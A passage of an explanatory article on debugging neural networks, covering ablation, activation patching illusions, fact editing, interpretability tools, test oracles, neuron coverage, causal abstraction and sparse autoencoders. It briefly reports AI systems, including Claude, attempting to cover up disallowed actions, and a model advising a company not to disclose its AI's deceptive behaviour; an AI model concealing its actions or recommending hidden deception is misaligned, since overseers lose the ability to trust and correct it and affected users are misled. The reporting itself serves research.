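The more recent *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether the other apparent backups really switch on. Suppose again that a part adds 2.0 to a score and that removing it lowers the score by only 0.6. A backup may have switched on and added 1.4. Alternatively, a later part may always subtract 0.7 for every 1.0 that the earlier part adds, so removing the earlier part also stops a subtraction of 1.4. The paper points out that one deletion cannot distinguish these cases. It instead treats an intervention as a dose on a scale where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is complete removal and −1 is the signal reversed. Halving the part's signal would lower the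 score by 0.3 if the later part subtracts in proportion, but by 1.0 if a backup stays off until the part is completely removed.

Patrawala and colleagues found that when they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer sometimes supplied part of what was missing, mostly early in the network.

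True backups are hard to find because removing one has no effect while the main part still works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes ablating twice. The method first removes a set of main parts A, then measures how much more each other part B matters:

growth(B) = effect of removing B once A has gone − effect of removing B alone.

The classic test is whether a model continues "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for this, including the backup heads, which the new method recovered. The method also helped complete circuits in eight other models. Programmers sometimes write backups into software too, but the source code shows the condition that activates them.

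*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair outside language models, in models that make predictions from tables of data. Ablating a layer could cause a large immediate drop in performance that later layers almost completely reversed. But in one model, TabPFN 2.5, the damage from ablating early layers typically remained.

### Values that the network never produces

A programmer who sets `i` to −5 can easily see that the loop never gives `i` a negative value. Activations have no declared range, so researchers may not notice when they have created an impossible state.

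Zero may be an unusual value for an activation, and setting an activation to zero can also shorten the residual stream considerably. In the invented example of a head in the last layer, raising S/S′ from 1.02 to 1.05 turns the loss of 0.21 into a gain of about 0.23. Rushing and Nanda saw this happen in a small model, where zeroing a real head sometimes raised the correct token's score, although the head had been helping to predict that token. An average value can be just as artificial as zero, as with the circle of weekdays.

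Patching inserts a value that the network computed on another prompt, but the combination of that value with the network's other values may be new. For example, if a researcher changes a singular subject to a plural one at one position, other positions may still encode the singular.

Steering often moves values furthest from their normal range. Patrawala and colleagues mention earlier work that had to raise features to as much as ten times their highest observed value, and suggest that weaker changes may fail because the next layer cancels them. In the experiment with "Who are you?", the strongest setting added a vector longer than the residual stream vector itself. Under strong steering, about a third of the replies changed when the experimenters processed the prompts in different batches, which should introduce only tiny rounding errors. The clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the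 580 that they reran appeared again. The smallpox reply shows what an extreme push does on one prompt, but it is weak evidence of the neuron's ordinary role.

One way to avoid artificial states is to change the input instead. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons and then write text based on the descriptions. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. The resulting values are extreme, but the network computes them itself, so its other activations are consistent with them.

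### A patch that works through a dormant path

Researchers often patch only one direction in a layer, because a feature may not have its own neuron. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can produce the expected output without revealing how the network normally works.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The first and third units are both equal to x, and the second is always 0. The output is

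y = 2h₂ + h₃,

so the network ignores h₁, and all the information travels through h₃. Suppose x is 3, and a researcher patches in values from a run where x is 5.

| What the researcher patches | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h₂ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h₃ | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. The two runs differ along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 because h₁ differs. Patching along that direction changes h₁ and h₂ by 1 each, and the change to h₂ raises the output by 2. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries x, although h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is 0 on every input.

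Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John, and also in factual recall. They still saw a use for patching along directions, and gave an example where it worked well because earlier research had already located the feature.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include explanations that both sides would accept as good. They also attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions. The dispute is partly about what a successful patch should show. If the aim is only to find a direction that controls the output, the patch in the last row of the table succeeds. But someone debugging the network wants to know what happened on the original input, where h₂ had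 no effect.

In the small example, the researcher can detect the problem by patching each component separately, or by checking whether h₂ ever varies in normal use. Patching whole neurons, even several at once, avoids this particular problem because each neuron then takes a value it had in a real run.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Changing an activation affects only one run, so researchers have to edit the weights to fix a fault permanently. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that locating the relevant information in a network often doesn't show which weights to edit.

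Hase and colleagues studied causal tracing, a method for locating a fact in a language model. The researcher first adds noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model can no longer give the right answer, and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. The model supposedly stores the fact where restoration does most to bring back the answer. Hase and colleagues compared these results with the success of edits at different layers and found almost no relationship. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little.

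In ordinary software, an edit can correct the output without fixing the fault. The fault in `average` is in the loop condition on line 3, but a programmer could also make the function return 6 by changing the last line to `return (double)(sum - a[n]) / n`, which subtracts the extra 90 and leaves the loop as it was. A successful change shows that the output depends on the edited line, but not that the fault was there.

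Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label does not mention the name. Editing this neuron could therefore affect two unrelated facts while leaving the model other ways to recall each one.

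The companion post reports a related problem with unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models did worse on the test, so anyone who judged the unlearning by their output would have thought it had worked.

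Weak evidence also suggests that the clearest place to read a concept is not the best place to disrupt it. Henry (2026) reports ablating concepts such as negation in 26 models in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, published on a personal research blog. In 304 of 442 model-concept pairs, ablation did more damage slightly after the region where the concept was most distinct than at the concept's peak. This was true in only 44% of cases for Google's Gemma models.

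### Three tools for debugging networks

Several teams have combined these operations into tools that resemble software debuggers. The main difference is that the meanings these tools display have to come from somewhere other than a compiler.

OpenAI released Transformer Debugger in 2024 for investigating small language models. A user can ask why the model chose one token over another, or why an attention head attended to a certain token. The tool finds the neurons, heads and sparse autoencoder latents that contributed, and traces the connections between them. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* describes its other parts, including a library with hooks for GPT-2 and a viewer that shows the text that most activates each component. Users can ablate a neuron and rerun the prompt without writing code.

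Monitor, which Transluce released later in 2024, works with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It groups the most active neurons by label and lets the user strengthen or suppress a group. The labels come from the explainer model that Choi and colleagues trained to describe neurons.

Transluce's write-up of Monitor describes a model that calls 9.11 larger than 9.8. Monitor showed active neurons with labels about the September 11 attacks and Bible verses (verse 9:11 comes after 9:8), and suppressing neurons of this kind corrected the answer. A reader of Transluce's announcement did the same with the question "How many rs are in berry?", which the model had answered with zero. After the reader suppressed neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently connected with "Rs" as an abbreviation for rupees, the model correctly answered two.

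The explanations for these repairs are less certain than the results. Choi and colleagues had found that neurons with Bible labels can be active on unrelated text. Software versions are also numbered 9.8, 9.9, 9.10, 9.11, so a neuron that tracks this kind of numbering in general could have caused the same mistake. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to test the neurons separately on verses, version numbers and ordinary decimals.

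Goodfire, a startup in San Francisco, released Silico in April 2026. According to MIT Technology Review's *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, users can examine neurons in open models, see which inputs activate them and trace their connections in both directions. They can also adjust the weights connected to a neuron, or filter the training data to prevent a fault from developing. AI agents do much of the work. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

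| Tool | Stop and read | Find where to look | Change a value | Source of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Debugger | Neurons, heads and autoencoder entries | Traces contributions to a chosen token | Ablates activations | Automatic explanations of each component's strongest activations |
| Monitor | Neurons | Groups active neurons by label | Strengthens or suppresses neurons | Labels from an explainer model |
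| Silico | Neurons and groups of neurons | Agents run experiments and trace connections | Adjusts weights or training data | Experiments by agents and users |

Such labels are becoming much more widely available. By November 2026, the open platform Neuronpedia covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. These explanations are all attributed meanings, so anyone who relies on one still has to check it against what the neuron does.

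An example from Goodfire shows how difficult it can be to infer why a model gave an answer from an intervention that changes it. Researchers described a company whose AI had deceived people 0.3% of the time, with 200 million users affected, and asked a model whether the company should make this public. The model answered no, on the grounds that disclosure would hurt the business. When the researchers boosted neurons associated with transparency and disclosure, the answer changed to yes nine times out of ten. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, concluded that the model already had the circuitry for ethical reasoning, but that its assessment of commercial risk outweighed it. The experiment does not establish this, because boosting neurons that favour disclosure would probably push the answer towards yes whatever had caused the original no.

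Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told MIT Technology Review that Silico looks useful but that Goodfire is only "adding precision to the alchemy". He said calling the work engineering "makes it sound more principled than it is".

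## No specification for the parts, and what would then count as a bug

When Goodfire's model advised a company not to disclose its AI's deceptive behaviour, the researchers could judge that answer by ordinary standards of honesty. They had no such standard for the neurons they boosted, because nobody has specified what those neurons' activations should be. A debugger's user needs a standard like this to find a fault, even though the debugger can display values without one.

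### Specifications, assertions and oracles

A specification is a statement of what a program or part of it should do. For `average`, it might be "return the sum of the first `n` elements divided by `n`". An assertion is a small specification inside the code that halts the program if a condition is false. If the programmer had put `assert(i < n)` just before the addition on line 4, the program would have halted when `i` reached 3.

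A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, treat an oracle D as a function that takes a record a of what happened in a test and returns true or false. They compare it with an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct:

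sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)
complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a).

For example, an oracle for `average` might check only that the result lies between the smallest and largest elements. This oracle is complete because every true average passes, and it rejects the faulty result of 36 for the array 4, 8, 6. But if the next four bytes in memory held 3 instead of 90, the function would return 7, and the oracle would wrongly accept it.

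Testers can also use metamorphic testing, which checks whether two outputs are related as they should be, without requiring the correct value of either. For example, doubling every element should double the average. With 90 still in memory after the array, the faulty function returns 36 for 4, 8, 6 but 42 instead of 72 for 8, 16, 12, which reveals the fault. Checking that reversing the array leaves the average unchanged would miss the fault, because the function returns 36 both times.

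Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely write specifications for conventional software either, and that the last resort is to ask a person who knows informally what the program is for. Nobody has that informal knowledge of a trained neuron.

Some oracles work inside a network even without a specification for its parts. If a calculation overflows and a neuron's value becomes "not a number", that is a fault whatever the neuron stands for. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes a tool that searches for inputs that cause such errors, and for inputs on which a network's output differs from that of a copy that uses less precise numbers. The original network serves as the oracle for the copy. Neither check would detect an ordinary value of 7.2 in a neuron that should have been 0.

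### Three levels at which a model can be wrong

People can ask what a whole system should do, what decides which version of it survives, and what each part should compute.

| Question | `average` | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What should the whole do? | Return the mean of `n` numbers | Behave as its developer's published documents describe |
| What decides which version survives? | The tests it has to pass | The training loss, including any ratings or rewards |
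| What should each part compute? | `i` should run from 0 to `n − 1` | Nobody has stated this |

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how each company wants its models to behave, so a person or another model can use them to judge a reply. Neither contains a rule for what any neuron, direction or layer should compute. Some parts do have specifications because people designed them, as with the networks Tracr compiles or the rule that attention must ignore later tokens.

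A model can meet the standard at one level and fail at another. For example, if raters prefer confident answers, training may reward a confident falsehood that the developer's document forbids. A programmer would recognise this as a mistake in the tests. Inspecting the code alone would not have revealed it, and the remedy is to change the tests.

### Why rules about behaviour leave the mechanism open

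A rule that gave the right output for every input would still not determine how to compute it. Two programs can sort any list correctly, one by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item and the other by sorting each half and merging them. Programmers often leave the method unspecified so that they can replace one with another. But whoever writes the sorting function chooses a method and gives its variables meanings that fit it.

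Training covers only a sample of cases, so mechanisms that would behave differently on other cases can fit the training data equally well. Suppose a developer trains a model to admit its mistakes, using conversations about code. A mechanism that makes the model admit mistakes everywhere would produce the same loss on every training example as one that does so only in conversations about code. Nothing in the training data favours one over the other, although the architecture and the starting weights might.

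In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained groups of networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their results diverged on harder inputs, such as pixelated photographs or eye images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

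McCoy, Min and Linzen found an extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. They also tested whether the copies recognised that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and the usual test could not have shown which copies would fail.

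The same problem affects the training companies use to make chatbots follow their behavioural documents. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has described in detail how it wants Claude to behave, so a missing behavioural specification cannot explain this. The training examples evidently fit several mechanisms, and training often produces a narrower one than the developers wanted.

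In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour. The models did better on that test but not in separate audits. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), published on the same blog, researchers first trained models to understand their behavioural specification. This changed how the models generalised from the alignment training that followed, so the alignment examples alone did not determine the result.

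Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate the causes of serious misbehaviour, including attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up disallowed actions. Such an investigation can start from a clear fault, because people know the model should not have concealed what it did. But when investigators look for the cause in the activations, they have no list of correct values to compare them with.

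### Neuron coverage, an idea borrowed from software testing

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run in at least one test. A line that has never run could contain any fault, so low coverage is a useful warning. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. A single test of `average` runs every line, including the faulty one. If the memory after the array happens to hold 0, the function still returns the correct answer, 6.

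For neural networks, code coverage is nearly useless because almost any input runs all the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead:

coverage = (neurons whose value exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons),

where t is a threshold such as 0.25. This measure does vary. The 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

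DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several networks for the same task disagree. The disagreement served as an oracle, because if two networks give different answers for the same digit, at least one of them is wrong. Neuron coverage was meant to show how thoroughly the tests had explored the network.

Later researchers refined the measure. One version, which *TensorFuzz* also describes, divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another adapts a strict standard from conventional software testing to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. It checks, for instance, whether a change in one neuron's sign can by itself change the sign of the other.

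The results were mostly discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the limited correlation described in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), found that tests generated to raise coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural, and were more biased towards particular answers. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that searching for faults by following the gradient works better than searching for higher coverage. However, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found some situations in which coverage measures are useful.

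The lack of designed semantics is a plausible reason, though these studies do not isolate the cause. Each line of a program has a job, so running it tests at least part of that job. InceptionV1's neuron 55, which responds to both cats and cars, would count as covered after one photograph of a cat, even if the tests included no cars. A feature spread over many neurons would not appear in the count. Even if tests covered every neuron in every range, they would not show whether any activation value was right.

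### Writing the specification afterwards

Researchers can still propose a specification for a network's parts after training and test whether the network follows it. The main formal framework for this is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, building on work by Beckers and Halpern.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher suspects that it works like this program:

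```
1  s = x + y
2  total = s + z
```

The researcher also needs a map from the program's variables to the network's activations, and guesses that a certain group of neurons holds `s`. To test the guess, they run the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 6, 8. They then do an interchange intervention by running the base input again with that group's activations replaced by those from the source run.

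In the program, the same swap replaces `s = 3` with `s = 10`, so the total becomes 10 + 3 = 13. Neither input gives 13 by itself, and other guesses about the neurons predict other totals.

| What the copied neurons carry | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| y | 10 |
| x + y | 13 |
| y + z | 15 |
| The final total | 18 |

One swap could produce the right number by luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps in which the network's output matches the program's is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

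A perfect score would still leave open whether the group stores the sum of x and y or stores them separately for a later layer to add, because every swap would give the same output either way. The program is a correct summary in both cases, but a researcher who mistakenly believed that the addition had already happened would look for a fault in the wrong layer. Swapping smaller pieces of the group could distinguish the two cases.

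### Variables that are not groups of neurons

The variable `s` may not have its own neurons. Imagine a layer of two numbers that stores `s` along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and z along (−0.8, 0.6), which are at right angles. A later layer reads both and adds them. For the base input, the layer holds

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 4.2),

and for the source input it holds (−0.4, 12.8). Copying only the first coordinate from the source run gives an output of 5.96, almost the same as the original 6. Copying only the second gives 18.04, and a researcher might conclude that this coordinate carries the final total. To change `s` alone, the researcher has to rotate the layer's coordinates, swap the one that now corresponds to `s`, and rotate back. This gives (3.6, 9.8), and the network outputs 13.

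In general, an alignment map φ converts activations into new coordinates and can also convert them back. If the researcher assigns some of those coordinates to `s`, the patched activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the coordinates for s taken from φ(h_source)).

Distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues' method for finding φ, starts with a rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the program's as often as possible. The network's weights do not change. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and examines what happens when φ can be more complicated than a rotation.

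A program that passes these tests could stand in for much of what a debugger relies on. It gives a variable a name, a location and an expected value, because `s` should equal x + y if the network adds in this order. But a program that describes a network accurately will reproduce the network's mistakes, so recognising them still requires an external standard, as it did with the machine code of `average`.

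### A map powerful enough to fit anything

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs it, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
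4. The algorithm's steps can fit into the order of the network's layers.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The addition example shows roughly why. Suppose the network adds y and z first and never computes x + y. Its activations differ for every combination of x, y and z, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover all three numbers from them. The map can then compute x + y itself and output the result as the variable `s`. When the researcher replaces that value, the inverse map returns activations that make the network output the new total. Every swap succeeds, even though the map is doing the addition that the researcher attributes to the network.

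The proof shows only that such maps exist, so the researchers also tried to train them. In one task, a small network receives four short lists of numbers and decides whether the statements "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. When the maps were rotations, the proposed variables became much harder to find in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network had already finished using them. With a more flexible map, made from an invertible neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even when the small network was untrained, with random weights.

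Sutter and colleagues also tested the Pythia family of language models on continuing a sentence about two people, like the earlier one about Mary and John. Their proposed program has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model cannot do the task, so the program cannot describe how the model does it.

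For the matching task, even flexible maps failed on one proposed algorithm, which copies the first list unchanged and does the rest in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think a larger map would have found the match, because the network does seem to retain the list.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only rotations, as the original method did. A rotation can't do much computing of its own, so a good score with one is better evidence about the network. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, the accuracy of rotations rose along with the model's performance, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

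But allowing only rotations assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions, and researchers have found variables stored differently, such as days of the week on a circle. A test restricted this way might miss such a variable or describe it badly. The accuracy of rotations also sometimes exceeded that of the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that rotations, too, can partly learn the task. They know of no principled rule for how complicated a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

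Another reply is to test the map on inputs it could not have memorised. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the map's training data. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the map failed. This is a strong practical check, and it fits the idea that an explanation should predict something new. An untrained network is also a useful control. If a method finds a program there, finding the same program after training should count for little.

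### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Limiting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can write XOR in several ways, including

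p and not q, where p = (A or B) and q = (A and B);
u or v, where u = (A and not B) and v = (B and not A).

| A | B | p | q | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both programs always give the right output, but their inner values differ. When A and B are both 1, p and q should be 1, while u and v should be 0. A debugger that displayed the network's inner values would therefore need a record of which program the network follows before it could flag any of them as wrong.

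Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of the XOR network in two ways. The first, which is common, is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in all. The second way, as in causal abstraction, is to start with a program and look for it in the network. They tried two programs and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each program.

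As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from programs. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

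Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same program in different parts of the network. But both locations would be correct if the network computed a variable twice, just as an optimized program can keep copies of a variable in a register and in memory. XOR is also an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Richer tasks may narrow the choice further, but nobody has shown that they narrow it to one explanation in a language model.

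Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest a stricter test that also justifies leaving out the rest of the network or combines several kinds of evidence.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the same motion in different terms and make identical predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. This standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to correct an output, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to say which inner value was wrong.

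Suppose the network that adds three numbers outputs 23 for 7 + 8 + 9, and two programs proposed as descriptions of how it works have passed every test so far. One researcher uses a program that adds x and y first, reads their supposed sum `s` as 14, and concludes that the network added 7 and 8 wrongly. Another uses a program that adds y and z first, reads that sum correctly as 17, and concludes that the network went wrong when adding 7 to 17. Knowing that the correct total is 24 doesn't show which researcher is right, but testing another input might. For 7 + 8 + 1, the network should output 15 if it adds 7 and 8 wrongly, or 16 if it goes wrong only when adding 7 to 17.

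## Recovering or building in meanings with dictionaries, text readouts and sparse training

To test whether a network adds 7 and 8 before it adds 9, a researcher first has to think of that possibility. A programmer doesn't need to guess, because the compiler has recorded the variables. Some researchers try to recover a similar record by training a second network to list what a layer represents. Others translate activations into words, or train networks whose parts are easier to read from the start. Each method is a possible substitute for debug information, so it is fair to test it against the five guarantees.

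### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of a larger one. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of strengths f, most of them zero, and then turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ is a function, such as the ReLU, that sets many of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and these directions are the entries of the dictionary, which researchers also call latents. Training minimises

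L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f),

where S(f) is a penalty that grows as f becomes less sparse, often simply the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries in this way on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The residual stream there is 768 numbers wide. The largest dictionary had 98,304 entries, of which about 44 were active at a time.

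In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, suppose the dictionary has learned all five directions, and the encoder takes a dot product with each, subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero. When only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the readings of 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 become 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. This removes the false readings but makes the true one too low. A later design, the JumpReLU, avoids this by leaving readings above a threshold unchanged and setting the rest to zero. Neither design can separate features 2 and 5 when both are on, because together they still look like feature 1.

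A dictionary has two main advantages over neurons. It can have more entries than the layer has dimensions, and it can be used in the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status. It also records where each entry is, which a debugger could use to compute the entry's strength. But each entry still needs a label, which can be wrong in the same ways as a neuron's label.

### What the dictionary leaves out

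Copying every value a debugger displays back into a program's memory should leave the program running exactly as before. Replacing a network's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary makes the network perform worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that doing this to activations in GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million entries, raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of the compute.

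Researchers can avoid this damage by keeping the error e = x − x̂ and changing the activation only along the direction of the entry they want to adjust. But a fault could lie in e, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't describe and that therefore has no labels. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of the error is predictable from the original activation, which suggests that dictionaries systematically miss some structure.

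Such an edit does not guarantee separate storage either, because the entries' directions overlap.

### An entry that misses the word "short"

As a dictionary grows, a broad entry often splits into narrower ones. In one published example, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into entries for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting need not cause trouble if a researcher can find all the narrower entries.

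A harder problem is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered by studying how models represent the first letter of a word. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, entry 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words, but not on "short". Entry 1085 was active on "short" and also carried the information about its first letter. Ablating entry 1085 made the model much worse at naming that letter, but had little effect if the "starts with S" direction was first removed from the entry.

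The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation contains s + t. A dictionary with a separate entry for each direction uses both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If one entry has the combined direction (s + t)/√2, it can rebuild the same activation alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" entry then has to stay off for "short", or the dictionary would add s twice. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so the penalty pushes training toward the second, even though its "starts with S" entry misses a word that starts with S.

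A conditional breakpoint on entry 6510 would therefore miss "short" without warning. GDB can display `<optimized out>` when compiler optimization has made a variable's value unavailable, but the dictionary gives 0 for "short", the same value it gives for words that don't start with S. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

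### Two dictionaries for the same layer

If dictionaries recovered features that were already there, two dictionaries trained on the same layer should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on identical data in the same order and varied only their random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

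The dictionaries shared only 42% of their entries in a small model, Pythia 160M, and only 30% in Llama 3 8B, where they had about 131,000 entries. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Some unmatched entries were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the description identified text that activates the entry.

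Paulo and Belrose found that the dictionaries agreed more when training penalised the sum of the strengths than when it kept a fixed number of the largest ones. Longer training also increased agreement, while adding entries reduced it.

The unmatched entries may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that entries which reappear across training runs contribute most to rebuilding activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable entries mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Their individual directions differ from run to run, but as a group they occupy similar regions of the activation space. Different dictionaries may therefore divide the same information differently, and good performance does not show which division is right. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*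 (2026) likewise concludes that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different entries. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 entries for the same layer of GPT-2. In the larger one, 657 entries had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information.

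Other entries in large dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. The researchers broke these down by training a second dictionary on the directions of the first. An entry for Albert Einstein split into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These breakdowns are approximate, because the second dictionary accounted for 55% of the variation in the first one's directions. But when GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the parts, it picked the matching original from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

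### Is there one correct list of features?

These results bear on the unsettled question of what a feature is. The simplest of several definitions Olah considers is a meaningful property of the input that people can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction. By this standard, dictionaries find many features but not a unique list, because two dictionaries can each contain good entries that the other lacks. Olah objects that this definition excludes any feature people don't understand.

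Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation can be decomposed into. The Einstein entry fits this definition poorly because it can be partly rebuilt from other entries. The entry for "starts with S" is not independent either, because its activation on a word depends on whether another entry has absorbed that word.

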